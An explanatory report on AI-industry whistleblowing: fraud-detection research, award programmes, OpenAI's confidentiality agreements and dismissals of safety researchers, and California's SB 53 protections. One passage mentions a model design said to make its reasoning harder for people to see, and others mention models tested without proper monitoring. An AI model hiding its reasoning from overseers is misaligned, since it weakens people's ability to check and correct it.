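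The researchers compared how often frauds that began before the scandal came to light at Andersen's former clients and at other companies. Suppose 3 percent of the former clients were found to have committed fraud, but only 1 percent of the others. If the two groups were equally likely to commit fraud before the scandal, ordinary scrutiny was finding at most a third of the frauds, and less than a third if the extra scrutiny also missed some.

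Their best estimate was about a third, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. Estimates from individual measures of misconduct ranged from 29 to 52 percent. The method depends on Andersen's clients having been no more dishonest than other companies. To support this assumption, the researchers cite earlier studies that found no difference between Andersen and other auditors in the accuracy of their clients' accounts.

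Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of the share of frauds that employees expose. If a third of frauds at large companies come to light, and employees expose 17 percent of those, then employees expose about 6 percent of all frauds at these companies. The studies define fraud somewhat differently, so the estimate could easily be off by a few points, but it is far below 40 percent.

It also suggests that 2 percent was optimistic. If a dozen people know about each fraud and decide independently whether to report it, a 6 percent chance that one of them exposes it implies about a 0.5 percent chance for each person. The true chance of reporting is probably higher, since an employee may report a fraud only after someone else has exposed it, or report it to an authority that does nothing. Most of these frauds also predate the SEC's award programme.

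### Whether paying for tips works

The SEC has run its whistleblower programme since 2011, under the Dodd-Frank Act. In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) studied its effects. They explain in a summary of their work that whistleblowers can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, but only if their information leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million.

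The SEC's whistleblower programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, according to SEC figures that Beri and Baker cite. This total doesn't show how much the SEC would have recovered without the tips, or how many frauds the awards prevented.

Deterrence is hard to measure because Dodd-Frank covered every US public company at almost the same time, leaving no obvious comparison group. For comparison, Berger and Lee used companies that already faced paid whistleblowers under state law. Before 2011, some states paid people who reported accounting fraud at companies in which the state's pension fund had invested. If awards deter fraud, Dodd-Frank should have had a larger effect on companies that these state laws did not cover.

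Those companies lowered their F-scores by up to 22 percent, more than the other group did, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. An F-score uses a company's accounts to estimate how likely the company is to have misstated them. In an earlier study, Lee found that exposure to paid whistleblowers under the state laws reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7 percent.

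These are probably the best estimates of how much awards deter corporate fraud, but F-scores measure warning signs rather than fraud, so a company could also improve its score by getting better at making false accounts look normal. Companies owned by pension funds may also have changed in other ways after the financial crisis. Both percentages are relative, so if 10 percent of companies would otherwise commit fraud, a 22 percent reduction would leave 7.8 percent still doing so.

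The federal False Claims Act lets people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Healthcare employees are more likely to have a case that qualifies because the US government pays for much of the country's healthcare. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 percent in other industries, and the difference remained after they adjusted for other industry characteristics. Whistleblowers in their sample who won False Claims Act suits received $46.7 million on average.

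The healthcare figures are also shares of detected cases. A reward might only have encouraged employees to report frauds before a journalist or regulator found them, without increasing the number of frauds detected.

Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos addressed this problem more directly in a 2021 study. They used appeals-court rulings that changed the financial incentives to sue under the False Claims Act in different parts of the United States. Where the incentives became stronger, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, and the share of suits that the government joined or that ended in a settlement rose. If the money had mainly attracted weak claims, that share should have fallen.

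In a 2018 study of US enforcement actions over false financial statements, Andrew Call and co-authors found that companies paid larger penalties, and guilty executives received longer prison sentences, when a whistleblower was involved. Regulators also began proceedings sooner in these cases. One explanation is that insiders supply evidence of who knew what, which is often the hardest part to prove. But whistleblowers may also be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would attract heavier penalties anyway.

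Awards may also lead people to delay reports. In an experiment with office workers and managers, Scheetz and Wall found that knowing about the Dodd-Frank awards appeared to make people more inclined to wait. Some participants seemed unsure whether the award depended on the size of the fraud or of the sanctions. Someone who thinks a fraud is still too small to qualify might wait for it to grow. The participants only said what they would do, and real witnesses might behave differently. Still, waiting for a dangerous AI model to become more dangerous would be worse than waiting for an accounting fraud to grow. A regulator could reduce the temptation to wait by paying more for early reports.

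Legal protection without awards has a weaker record. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of public companies who reported fraud, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it changed how many frauds employees exposed. Over the same period, the share that auditors exposed rose from 6 to 24 percent, which the researchers linked to a new auditing standard that gave accountants more responsibility for finding fraud. Their data end in 2004, so they may have missed later effects.

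### Thirty whistleblowers

None of these studies is about AI, and most include little about the people who reported. Beri and Baker wrote theirs to help governments design an AI whistleblower office. They drew their 30 cases from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The most common industries were intelligence (20 percent) and energy (17 percent). They typically spent 1.5 to 3 hours on each case, using news reports and, where possible, interviews with the whistleblower.

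Some percentages are ranges because some cases were unclear. For example, 17 of the 30 whistleblowers definitely suffered retaliation and another three may have, so the retaliation rate is 57 to 67 percent.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
| --- | --- |
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive, at least in part | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
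| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Made their first report to someone outside | 50% |
| Made their last report to someone outside | At least 83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Saw their career suffer | 43–57% |
| Saw their career benefit | 17–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside the organisation, but most ended up going outside. If companies had handled internal reports well, many of these cases might not have become public. Internal reporting also means that a regulator may hear about a problem only after managers have had time to prepare.

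Continuing wrongdoing lasted a median of three years, but the mean was about seven, mainly because two cases lasted 26 and 38 years. Even three years is long enough for an AI developer to release several generations of models before anyone stops the violation.

Other samples suggest even more retaliation. Among the employees in Dyck and colleagues' study whose names became public, 82 percent said they were fired, quit under duress or had their duties changed significantly. *A Public Calling for Private Employees* cites another 2021 finding by Dey and co-authors that employers retaliated in the vast majority of False Claims Act cases. Some of the difference may come from differing definitions of retaliation, and people suing their employer have a reason to describe its behaviour that way.

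Beri and Baker's sample contains only famous, successful cases. It probably understates how many whistleblowers want anonymity, because reporters prefer stories with a named whistleblower. It may also exaggerate how long wrongdoing lasts, if scandals become famous partly because they went on for years. Even a representative sample of only 30 cases would leave much uncertainty. If 17 of 30 suffered retaliation, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 73 percent.

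### What an AI whistleblower office should do

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations, including large awards similar to the SEC's and penalties high enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the law. Unless the penalties are very large, they would set awards for AI above the SEC's 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, because employees of leading developers may have to give up lucrative careers. They might exclude from awards people such as auditors, who already have an incentive to look for violations.

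They also want the law to ban retaliation, and they want witness protection for people threatened with violence. The office should accept anonymous tips, through a lawyer or an online platform, and have strong enough cybersecurity to keep identities secret. It needs enough staff and money to process tips properly. It should publicise itself through press releases and mandatory training, build trust through public endorsements and visible competence, and advise people who aren't sure whether they have seen a violation.

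The evidence for these recommendations is uneven. The case for banning retaliation is strong, because most of the whistleblowers suffered it and at least 43 percent had feared it. At least 40 percent had doubted that anyone would act on their report, which supports spending money on staff. Witness protection seems reasonable for a small number of people, but the evidence for it comes from only four cases.

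Beri and Baker's own data provide little evidence about awards, because only four of their 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them, so they rely mainly on economic theory, experiments and the SEC's record. They also recommend allowing anonymous tips, though few of their whistleblowers sought anonymity. They attribute the low number to the bias towards famous cases and to the stress the whistleblowers were under, which is plausible. Anonymous tips are also easy to allow, so the recommendation doesn't need much evidence.

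Beri and Baker also warn that if a government introduces very large penalties and awards all at once, AI companies may become more hostile to later rules and may use the whistleblower programme as an argument against audits. They suggest that expanding the programme gradually may work better in some circumstances. However, a small programme may look unsuccessful in its early years simply because few people have heard of it, as may have happened at the SEC.

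### How much carries over to AI

Insiders have an advantage in both finance and AI because they learn about violations through their ordinary work, while outsiders have to search for them. Dyck and colleagues found that access to inside information made a group 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud. This effect disappeared when they gave more weight to the largest cases, perhaps because outsiders thought those were worth the effort to investigate. An AI developer's internal tests are harder for outsiders to find out about, so insiders probably have a larger advantage in AI than in finance.

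Many financial frauds also leave traces that outsiders can follow. Public companies have to publish accounts in a standard format, and analysts and investors can make money by finding errors in them. When a fraud is revealed, the share price falls and shareholders sue. In the 216 cases, the price fell by an average of about 20 percent in the two days around the revelation. An AI developer that hides a failed test may have published no numbers that look wrong, and if the model never causes an accident, nobody has a loss to sue over. Employees might therefore expose a larger share of detected AI violations than the 17 percent they exposed in corporate fraud, even if far fewer violations are detected overall.

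Financial rules are also older and clearer. Accountants can disagree about how to value an asset, but a company that invents $50 million in sales has obviously broken the rules. An AI employee may have to decide whether a safeguard was "appropriate" under a framework that the company wrote a few months earlier. A regulator could expect more reports that turn out to be disagreements, and more employees to stay silent because they aren't sure. This is a good reason to create the advice service that Beri and Baker propose, which would probably help AI employees more than it would help accountants.

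The difference in penalties may matter most. The SEC pays awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million. California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so no single violation would qualify under the SEC's rule. The EU's fines for AI companies are large enough to fund substantial awards. Ganz and Koch argue that fines for retaliating against whistleblowers should be a proportion of revenue, since a large developer could treat a fixed sum as a business expense. The same reasoning applies to penalties for the underlying violations.

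California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers but offers no awards for tips, so Sarbanes-Oxley is a closer precedent for it than Dodd-Frank, which does offer awards. Evidence that awards deter fraud is therefore little help in predicting the effects of SB 53 as it stands, and is more useful as an argument for adding awards to the law.

Employees of AI companies may also need to report a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Only 20 percent of Beri and Baker's cases were mainly about safety violations, but one closely resembles the situation at an AI developer. David Lochridge was director of marine operations at OceanGate, a company that built an experimental submersible called Titan to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. OceanGate had chosen not to have the vessel independently certified. In January 2018 Lochridge warned managers in writing that the hull might be unsafe,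 and the company fired him. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, which passed the safety concerns to the Coast Guard. OceanGate later began taking passengers to the wreck, and in June 2023 Titan imploded during a dive, killing all five people on board.

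## What keeps AI employees from reporting

David Lochridge was sure enough of his concerns about OceanGate's hull to put them in writing, and he lost his job as a result. An AI employee who has seen a failed test faces a similar decision, often with less certainty. In the invented case, an engineer who suspects that the published summary is false has to work out whether they know enough to report it, whether what happened is illegal, whom they are allowed to tell, whether anyone will act, and what they would lose by reporting.

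Several moderate doubts can together stop most witnesses from reporting. If half of witnesses get past each of the five doubts, independently, only about 3 percent will report (0.5⁵), which is close to the 2 percent guessed earlier. A reform that removed one doubt completely would raise the figure to about 6 percent. With a dozen witnesses, the chance of at least one report would rise from about 32 to 54 percent. The doubts are not really independent, since a person who is sure of the facts will probably also expect a better hearing, but the example helps explain why fixing one problem may help less than its advocates hope.

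### Knowing enough

Few employees see a whole violation. The engineer who ran the intrusion test knows its score but may not know what managers discussed afterwards, and whoever wrote the summary may never have opened the raw results. At OpenAI, different staff noticed separate warning signs in May and June, and anyone who knew about only one could reasonably have thought it was minor.

An employee who suspects a violation could become more certain by opening another team's folder or asking a colleague what happened to the fifth network. But this may break company rules, and it leaves a record. If the employee later reports the violation, they may have to explain why they read a file they didn't need for their work.

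An employee who sees a worrying test result may have nobody safe to ask for advice. The people best able to judge the result are colleagues, who may be involved, and outside safety researchers, whom the employee may not be allowed to consult.

### Dangers that break no law

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to VentureBeat. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct and the risks they feared weren't illegal yet (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

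The signatories asked AI companies to do four things:

- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop punishing such criticism by withholding money or shares that people have already earned
- create an anonymous process through which current and former staff can take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation
- support open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected
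- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

A company would lose little by granting the first request. The last request is much harder to accept, because each employee would decide when the other processes had failed and which secrets the public needed to know.

All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously, which suggests they feared their employer. But the letter gave regulators nothing to investigate. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the group called OpenAI reckless without offering many details. *The Open Letter*, from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, complained that the signatories had written about legal agreements instead of describing dangers. The signatories may have had details that their agreements kept them from sharing,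 or they may have been worried about where the technology was heading rather than about any particular event. In either case, the letter is evidence that employees felt unable to speak, but it isn't evidence that a company was hiding a violation.

SB 53 has since made some of the conduct behind these worries a possible violation. To tell whether a particular worry involves one, an engineer would have to read both the company's framework and the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and might still need a lawyer.

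### Equity in exchange for silence

The agreements the signatories had in mind had become public a month earlier. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned. The agreement lasted for life and barred employees from revealing that it existed, so they could not warn their former colleagues about it.

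Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, say he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity. After the reports appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in its documents. OpenAI dropped the requirement and released most former employees from their promises.

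Altman's first point may well be true, but a former employee who had read the agreement would keep quiet without OpenAI having to enforce it.

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to give up their right to whistleblower awards, and that the non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to report, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork. *The Information* also reports that those terms are gone.

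The complaint concerned the wording of the agreements rather than a particular safety failure. The wording matters because even an unenforceable clause can stop employees from reporting if they think it is binding, and few engineers know which clauses a court would refuse to enforce.

### Reporting channels that staff may not trust

OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked companies about their policies. According to its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic answered that it had an internal policy and expected to share more soon, and Google pointed to its public code of conduct and several internal policies.

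Publishing an internal policy helps staff even though they can already read it. They can then read it on their own device without the company knowing, and show it to a lawyer without wondering whether that breaks a rule.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's whistleblowing policy as too general about how it protects employees who use it. The company's reporting channels also run through its legal team, which would have to defend OpenAI if the report were true. These lawyers are well placed to recognise a violation and make the company fix it, but an employee who suspects that senior managers approved a false summary would have good reason not to report to them.

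The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin, has campaigned for companies to publish their policies. One company, which The Information did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

Nobody has yet published good figures on how many AI employees know and trust their company's reporting channels. In June 2026, AIWI and Coventry University were still collecting responses to an anonymous survey open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what employees know about raising concerns, what stops them from doing so, and how their company evaluates the concerns it receives. AIWI tells anyone reading the invitation on a work device to switch to a personal one. The results may not represent all staff, because the most frightened employees may not answer and those with a grievance may be especially keen to.

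So far there are only anecdotes. Some insiders have told campaigners that they didn't know their company's procedures well and felt uncomfortable asking. At least one expected to face subtle consequences, rather than dismissal, for using the official channel.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and programme manager Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, and Korbak had been its technical contact for METR.

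OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later described a pattern of misconduct that included several violations, but gave no specifics. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

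The *Journal*'s later reporting, summarised in the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), gives more detail. The inquiry reportedly began after a September news article about the design of OpenAI's new Astra model, which was said to improve performance while making the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside reviewers it had invited to study the intrusion. Its security team called the researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the chats with Greenblatt had disappearing messages turned on.

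The three published a four-page letter on 8 October. They denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press and wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". Forlini and Koch report each person's account of what OpenAI had told them.

| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave, by the employee's account | The employee's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
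| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI has not publicly confirmed these reasons, and it did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini. It has not published what information it thinks the three shared, or any evidence that they shared it. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The disappearing messages prove little, because many people use that setting for privacy and it also deletes messages that might have cleared the three.

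Some politicians quickly described the three as whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, was more cautious in a post that Nolan quotes, written before the letter appeared. Bullock explained that California law generally protects people who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their own company, but that disclosure to a private safety organisation "is not protected by any law that I'm aware of" and probably shouldn't be. Bullock added that this didn't make the dismissals right, and withheld judgement until more facts came out.

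I find no reason to doubt the legal point, and the policy point is reasonable too.

Without some limit, an employee could hand a company's designs to any group that called itself a safety organisation. But OpenAI had asked some of its staff to talk to such groups. Greenblatt had recently been there at the company's invitation, and a researcher might honestly misjudge which later conversations that invitation covered. Model designs are a different subject from the intrusion, though, and if OpenAI's suspicions are right, it would not have been hard to tell that the invitation didn't cover them.

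On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that their letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. The lawmakers asked what the three people OpenAI had dismissed had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but their questions suggest that they knew little more than the public did.

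Korbak, Balesni and Wang say they were doing their jobs rather than reporting a violation, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI dismissed them to conceal one. But their dismissal probably makes their colleagues less willing to speak. The three wrote that current employees were "afraid to speak", which is plausible, although they are in a dispute with the company. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, colleagues who don't know what the three did can't tell which conversations are safe.

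### What a company may reasonably keep secret

OpenAI has good reason to look hard for leaks. A competitor could save months of work with a description of how a new model is built, and an attacker could use a map of the company's systems. A few weeks before the dismissals became public, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, according to the Free Press Journal. A security team that finds disappearing messages can't know in advance whether they concern safety research or the sale of secrets.

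Safety staff often want strict secrecy themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company needed to protect its model weights and research secrets better against espionage, and received an official warning for it, according to his account in *OpenAI #8*, a post by Mowshowitz. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that in April 2024 OpenAI dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner disputed the allegation, saying that the document was a harmless brainstorming paper that three outside researchers had seen.

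Confidentiality rules need not prevent tips to a regulator. A company can forbid staff to discuss model designs with competitors, journalists and outside researchers, and state in the same policy that they may still report to the authorities. LawAI notes that California already prohibits employers from adopting policies that stop staff from reporting violations. A company could also give staff a list of the outside evaluators they may talk to and the topics they may discuss. Such a list would have made the October dispute easier to judge, whoever is right.

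### Whether anyone will act

An employee who is free to report may still doubt that it will help. Months before the Hugging Face intrusion, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to the House Democrats' letter, which relied on the *New York Times*. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. According to Constantin, the lawmakers also said that OpenAI didn't mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress in August.

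If this account is accurate, the two employees took a specific concern to people who could fix it, as a company would want, and later events supported them. Their warning may not have been about a violation, since in August OpenAI itself was asking California to make such monitoring compulsory. But a colleague who watched this happen might reasonably conclude that another warning would be a waste of time.

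In the cases AIWI has collected from AI and large technology companies, most people raised their concerns internally first and usually went outside after that failed. Six of the cases are named and 16 are anonymous, and the anonymous insiders went through journalists. About 73 percent of these people therefore stayed anonymous, compared with the 13 percent who sought anonymity in Beri and Baker's sample of famous whistleblowers. AIWI can only count cases it hears about, but the difference is large enough to suggest that many AI insiders will talk only if nobody can identify them. Some information may therefore be going to journalists when a regulator could have made better use of it.

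Other employees leave instead of reporting. The economist Albert Hirschman observed in 1970 that unhappy members of an organisation can complain or leave, and that an easy exit can reduce the number of complaints. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI, and suspected that similar worries lay behind other resignations. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems, its head of ethics and a former head of mission alignment all left within a short period. People leave jobs for many reasons, and these departures are not evidence of hidden violations. But anyone who leaves quietly loses access to the records that would support a later report, and when a senior person leaves, the remaining staff lose someone they might have trusted with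 a concern.

### What an employee stands to lose

Kokotajlo's stake of nearly $2 million was close to the cost of reporting assumed in the earlier example about rewards. OpenAI no longer threatens vested equity, but a dismissed employee normally still loses unvested equity. If an engineer joins with a $4 million share grant that vests evenly over four years and the company dismisses them after one, the engineer keeps $1 million and loses $3 million. Under SB 53, the company would pay at most $1 million for the violation the engineer reported.

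A report can also reduce the value of the shares the engineer keeps. If the news cut the share price by 20 percent, about the average fall in Dyck and colleagues' fraud cases, the remaining $1 million would shrink by $200,000. Coworkers would lose money too, which can make a whistleblower unpopular with people who had nothing to do with the violation. This may be worse at a company preparing to list its shares, because it has more to lose from a scandal and its employees may be waiting for their first good chance to sell.

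Foreign employees may also lose the right to stay in the country. Someone on an H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change immigration status or leave. Beri and Baker suggest giving S visas to international AI whistleblowers. The United States created these visas for witnesses who help with criminal and terrorism cases, so Congress would probably have to widen them to cover someone who reports a civil violation of SB 53. There is little public evidence on how often the fear of losing a visa keeps AI employees from reporting, but employees with that fear would also be unlikely to disclose it.

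Few companies train the most capable models, and their senior researchers tend to know each other. An engineer with a reputation for leaking could find that most of the obvious employers won't hire them. Nonprofits that evaluate models might be more welcoming, but they pay less and depend on the same companies for access. But AI companies compete fiercely for good researchers, and some people do well after publicly breaking with their employer. Aschenbrenner later founded a large investment fund. Such examples will be more reassuring to famous researchers than to junior engineers or contractors.

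Employees face social pressure as well as pressure over money and careers. Whistleblowers had to overcome it in 40 to 80 percent of the cases Beri and Baker studied. These people reported anyway, so the pressure may be stronger among those who didn't. OpenAI's request to see personal phones may also make employees fear that the company will find messages to a lawyer or a regulator.

### Why retaliation is hard to prove

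In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotic content in ChatGPT. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Sayidali and colleagues recount that she had also raised concerns about child safety and was dismissed within weeks of her objections. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised.

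The timing fits both accounts. OpenAI may have acted on a genuine complaint from the colleague, or it may have used the complaint to remove somebody inconvenient. Both motives may have played a part, since a company may investigate a critic for something it would overlook in a more agreeable executive. The best evidence would be what managers wrote to each other before the decision, and OpenAI holds those messages. Transformer notes that most of the company's staff work at will, which means it can generally dismiss them without giving a reason.

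Suppose that 100 employees at various companies object to a product in a given year, and their employers soon dismiss four of them for unrelated misconduct and another four in retaliation. All eight employers give a reason other than the objection, which the dismissed employees may dispute. Outsiders and most colleagues can't tell which dismissals were retaliation. Colleagues who see eight people lose their jobs after speaking up may therefore fear retaliation twice as much as its actual rate justifies, and an honest company can't easily reduce that fear without publishing personal details about the people it dismissed.

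The executive objected to a product decision, and nothing public suggests that she was reporting a hidden violation. If she sued, she might therefore have to show that the law protected her objection before a judge would consider why OpenAI dismissed her.

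## Which reports the law protects

A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making. Whether an objection like the OpenAI executive's qualifies depends on whom the law covers, what they may report and whom they may tell. Someone who fails any of these three tests usually gets no protection. For those who pass, the value of the protection depends on which kinds of retaliation the law prohibits and what the employee can recover if the employer retaliates anyway.

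### California's general law

Most people who build frontier models in the United States work in California, where their main protection is section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that the section doesn't mention AI. It covers employees in every industry. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code*, they may report anything they have reasonable cause to believe violates a state or federal statute, or a local, state or federal rule. They may report it to any government or law enforcement agency, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

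"Reasonable cause" means that an employee who is wrong is still protected if the mistake was reasonable. This would probably cover an engineer who saw that the model broke into five networks but missed a later argument about what the framework meant by "reliably".

The section applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job. This matters for safety researchers, who routinely report problems. Ganz and Koch warn that without such a rule, an employer can argue that a researcher was just doing their job and so was not a whistleblower.

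According to *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a California workplace notice, employers may not retaliate against a whistleblower, someone they mistake for one, or an employee who reported a previous employer. They also may not punish anyone for refusing to take part in a violation, so an engineer could refuse to write the false summary in the invented case. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows that the section also protects an employee whose relative made the report, which could matter to couples who work for the same developer.

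An employee who sues has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, though it need not have been the main reason. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. The law firm Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) notes that the California Supreme Court confirmed in 2022 that courts must use this test. Some courts had applied an older test, which required the employee to show that the company's stated reason was a pretext.

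Suppose a company dismisses an engineer five months after a tip and blames missed deadlines. An email in which a manager complains about both the deadlines and the tip would probably be enough for the first step. The company would then need strong evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer for the deadlines alone, such as records of colleagues dismissed for missing deadlines. If it had dismissed the engineer within 90 days of the tip, California law would have presumed retaliation from the start, and the company would have had to rebut that. These rules make the company bear more of the risk when a manager's motives are unclear.

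An employee who wins their case can get the job back, along with lost wages, legal fees and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 from the employer. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, so the penalty is less than a week's pay. They also report that 44 to 57 percent of that pay is equity. An engineer who spent a year out of work and recovered only the cash portion would get back about $240,000 to $312,000. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably count the lost equity too, but they want legislatures to require it explicitly.

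### Trade secrets

Section 1102.5 has a large exception for trade secrets. It does not apply to company policies that protect them, or to action against employees who break their confidentiality. The version of the code on Justia shows that the exception dates back to at least 2005. A developer could therefore argue that it dismissed an engineer for handing over secret test results rather than for reporting a violation.

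Federal law partly protects the engineer. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, nobody is civilly or criminally liable for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do it solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But this immunity doesn't by itself stop the company from firing the engineer. It also requires a suspected violation, so it doesn't cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law.

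Many reports can avoid the problem. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) argues that a company's testing method might be a trade secret, but the finding of a serious risk is not. The engineer in the invented case could tell the Attorney General that the model broke into five networks, that the summary reported a pass, and where the company keeps the results, without explaining how the company trained the model.

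### What SB 53 adds, and for whom

SB 53 added a second protection, section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, for "covered employees" of frontier developers, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a court could limit this definition to the part of the safety team that works on catastrophic risks, or extend it to anyone with some responsibility for information security. Among the dozen people who know about the failed intrusion test, the engineers who ran it would probably be covered, but a communications manager who edited the summary might not be.

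Covered employees may report violations of SB 53, as any employee already could under section 1102.5. The main addition is that they may also warn of a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

The catastrophic-risk threshold makes this protection hard to rely on. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A warning would not qualify if it concerned a model that seemed likely to kill 49 people, or one that could kill hundreds across separate incidents that each fell below the threshold. Cyberattacks count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a researcher who expects criminals to direct the model in attacks on hospitals would probably have no protection.

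An employee also has to judge probabilities. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a model will help somebody make a pathogen that kills 5,000 people. The harm is far above the threshold, but the risk must also be "foreseeable and material", and the law sets no minimum probability for that. A colleague with the same evidence might put the chance at 0.01 percent. The researcher needs only reasonable cause for the belief, but would have to risk their job on a court agreeing that the cause was reasonable.

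Covered employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from companies, is not on the list, although any employee can report a violation to it under the general law. The Institute for Law & AI adds that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. Neither section covers reports to journalists or private safety organisations, which is why Charlie Bullock doubted that the law would protect the kind of disclosure OpenAI alleged in October.

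Section 1107.1, as published on FindLaw, is stronger than the general law in some respects and weaker in others. Section 1102.5 forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents reporting. Section 1107.1 also forbids contracts that do so, a direct response to the kind of confidentiality agreement criticized in the 2024 open letter, and it has no exception for trade secrets. But it lacks the 90-day presumption and the rule protecting reports that are part of someone's job. The second omission matters because handling these risks is by definition the job of every covered employee. A developer could try to argue that a researcher who put a warning in a weekly risk report was not making a protected disclosure.

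A covered employee can also ask a court for a temporary order, such as reinstatement, before the case is decided. The court must consider whether retaliation would frighten other employees, and the order stays in force during an appeal. For a foreign engineer with 60 days to find a new visa sponsor, getting the job back quickly could be worth more than damages several years later.

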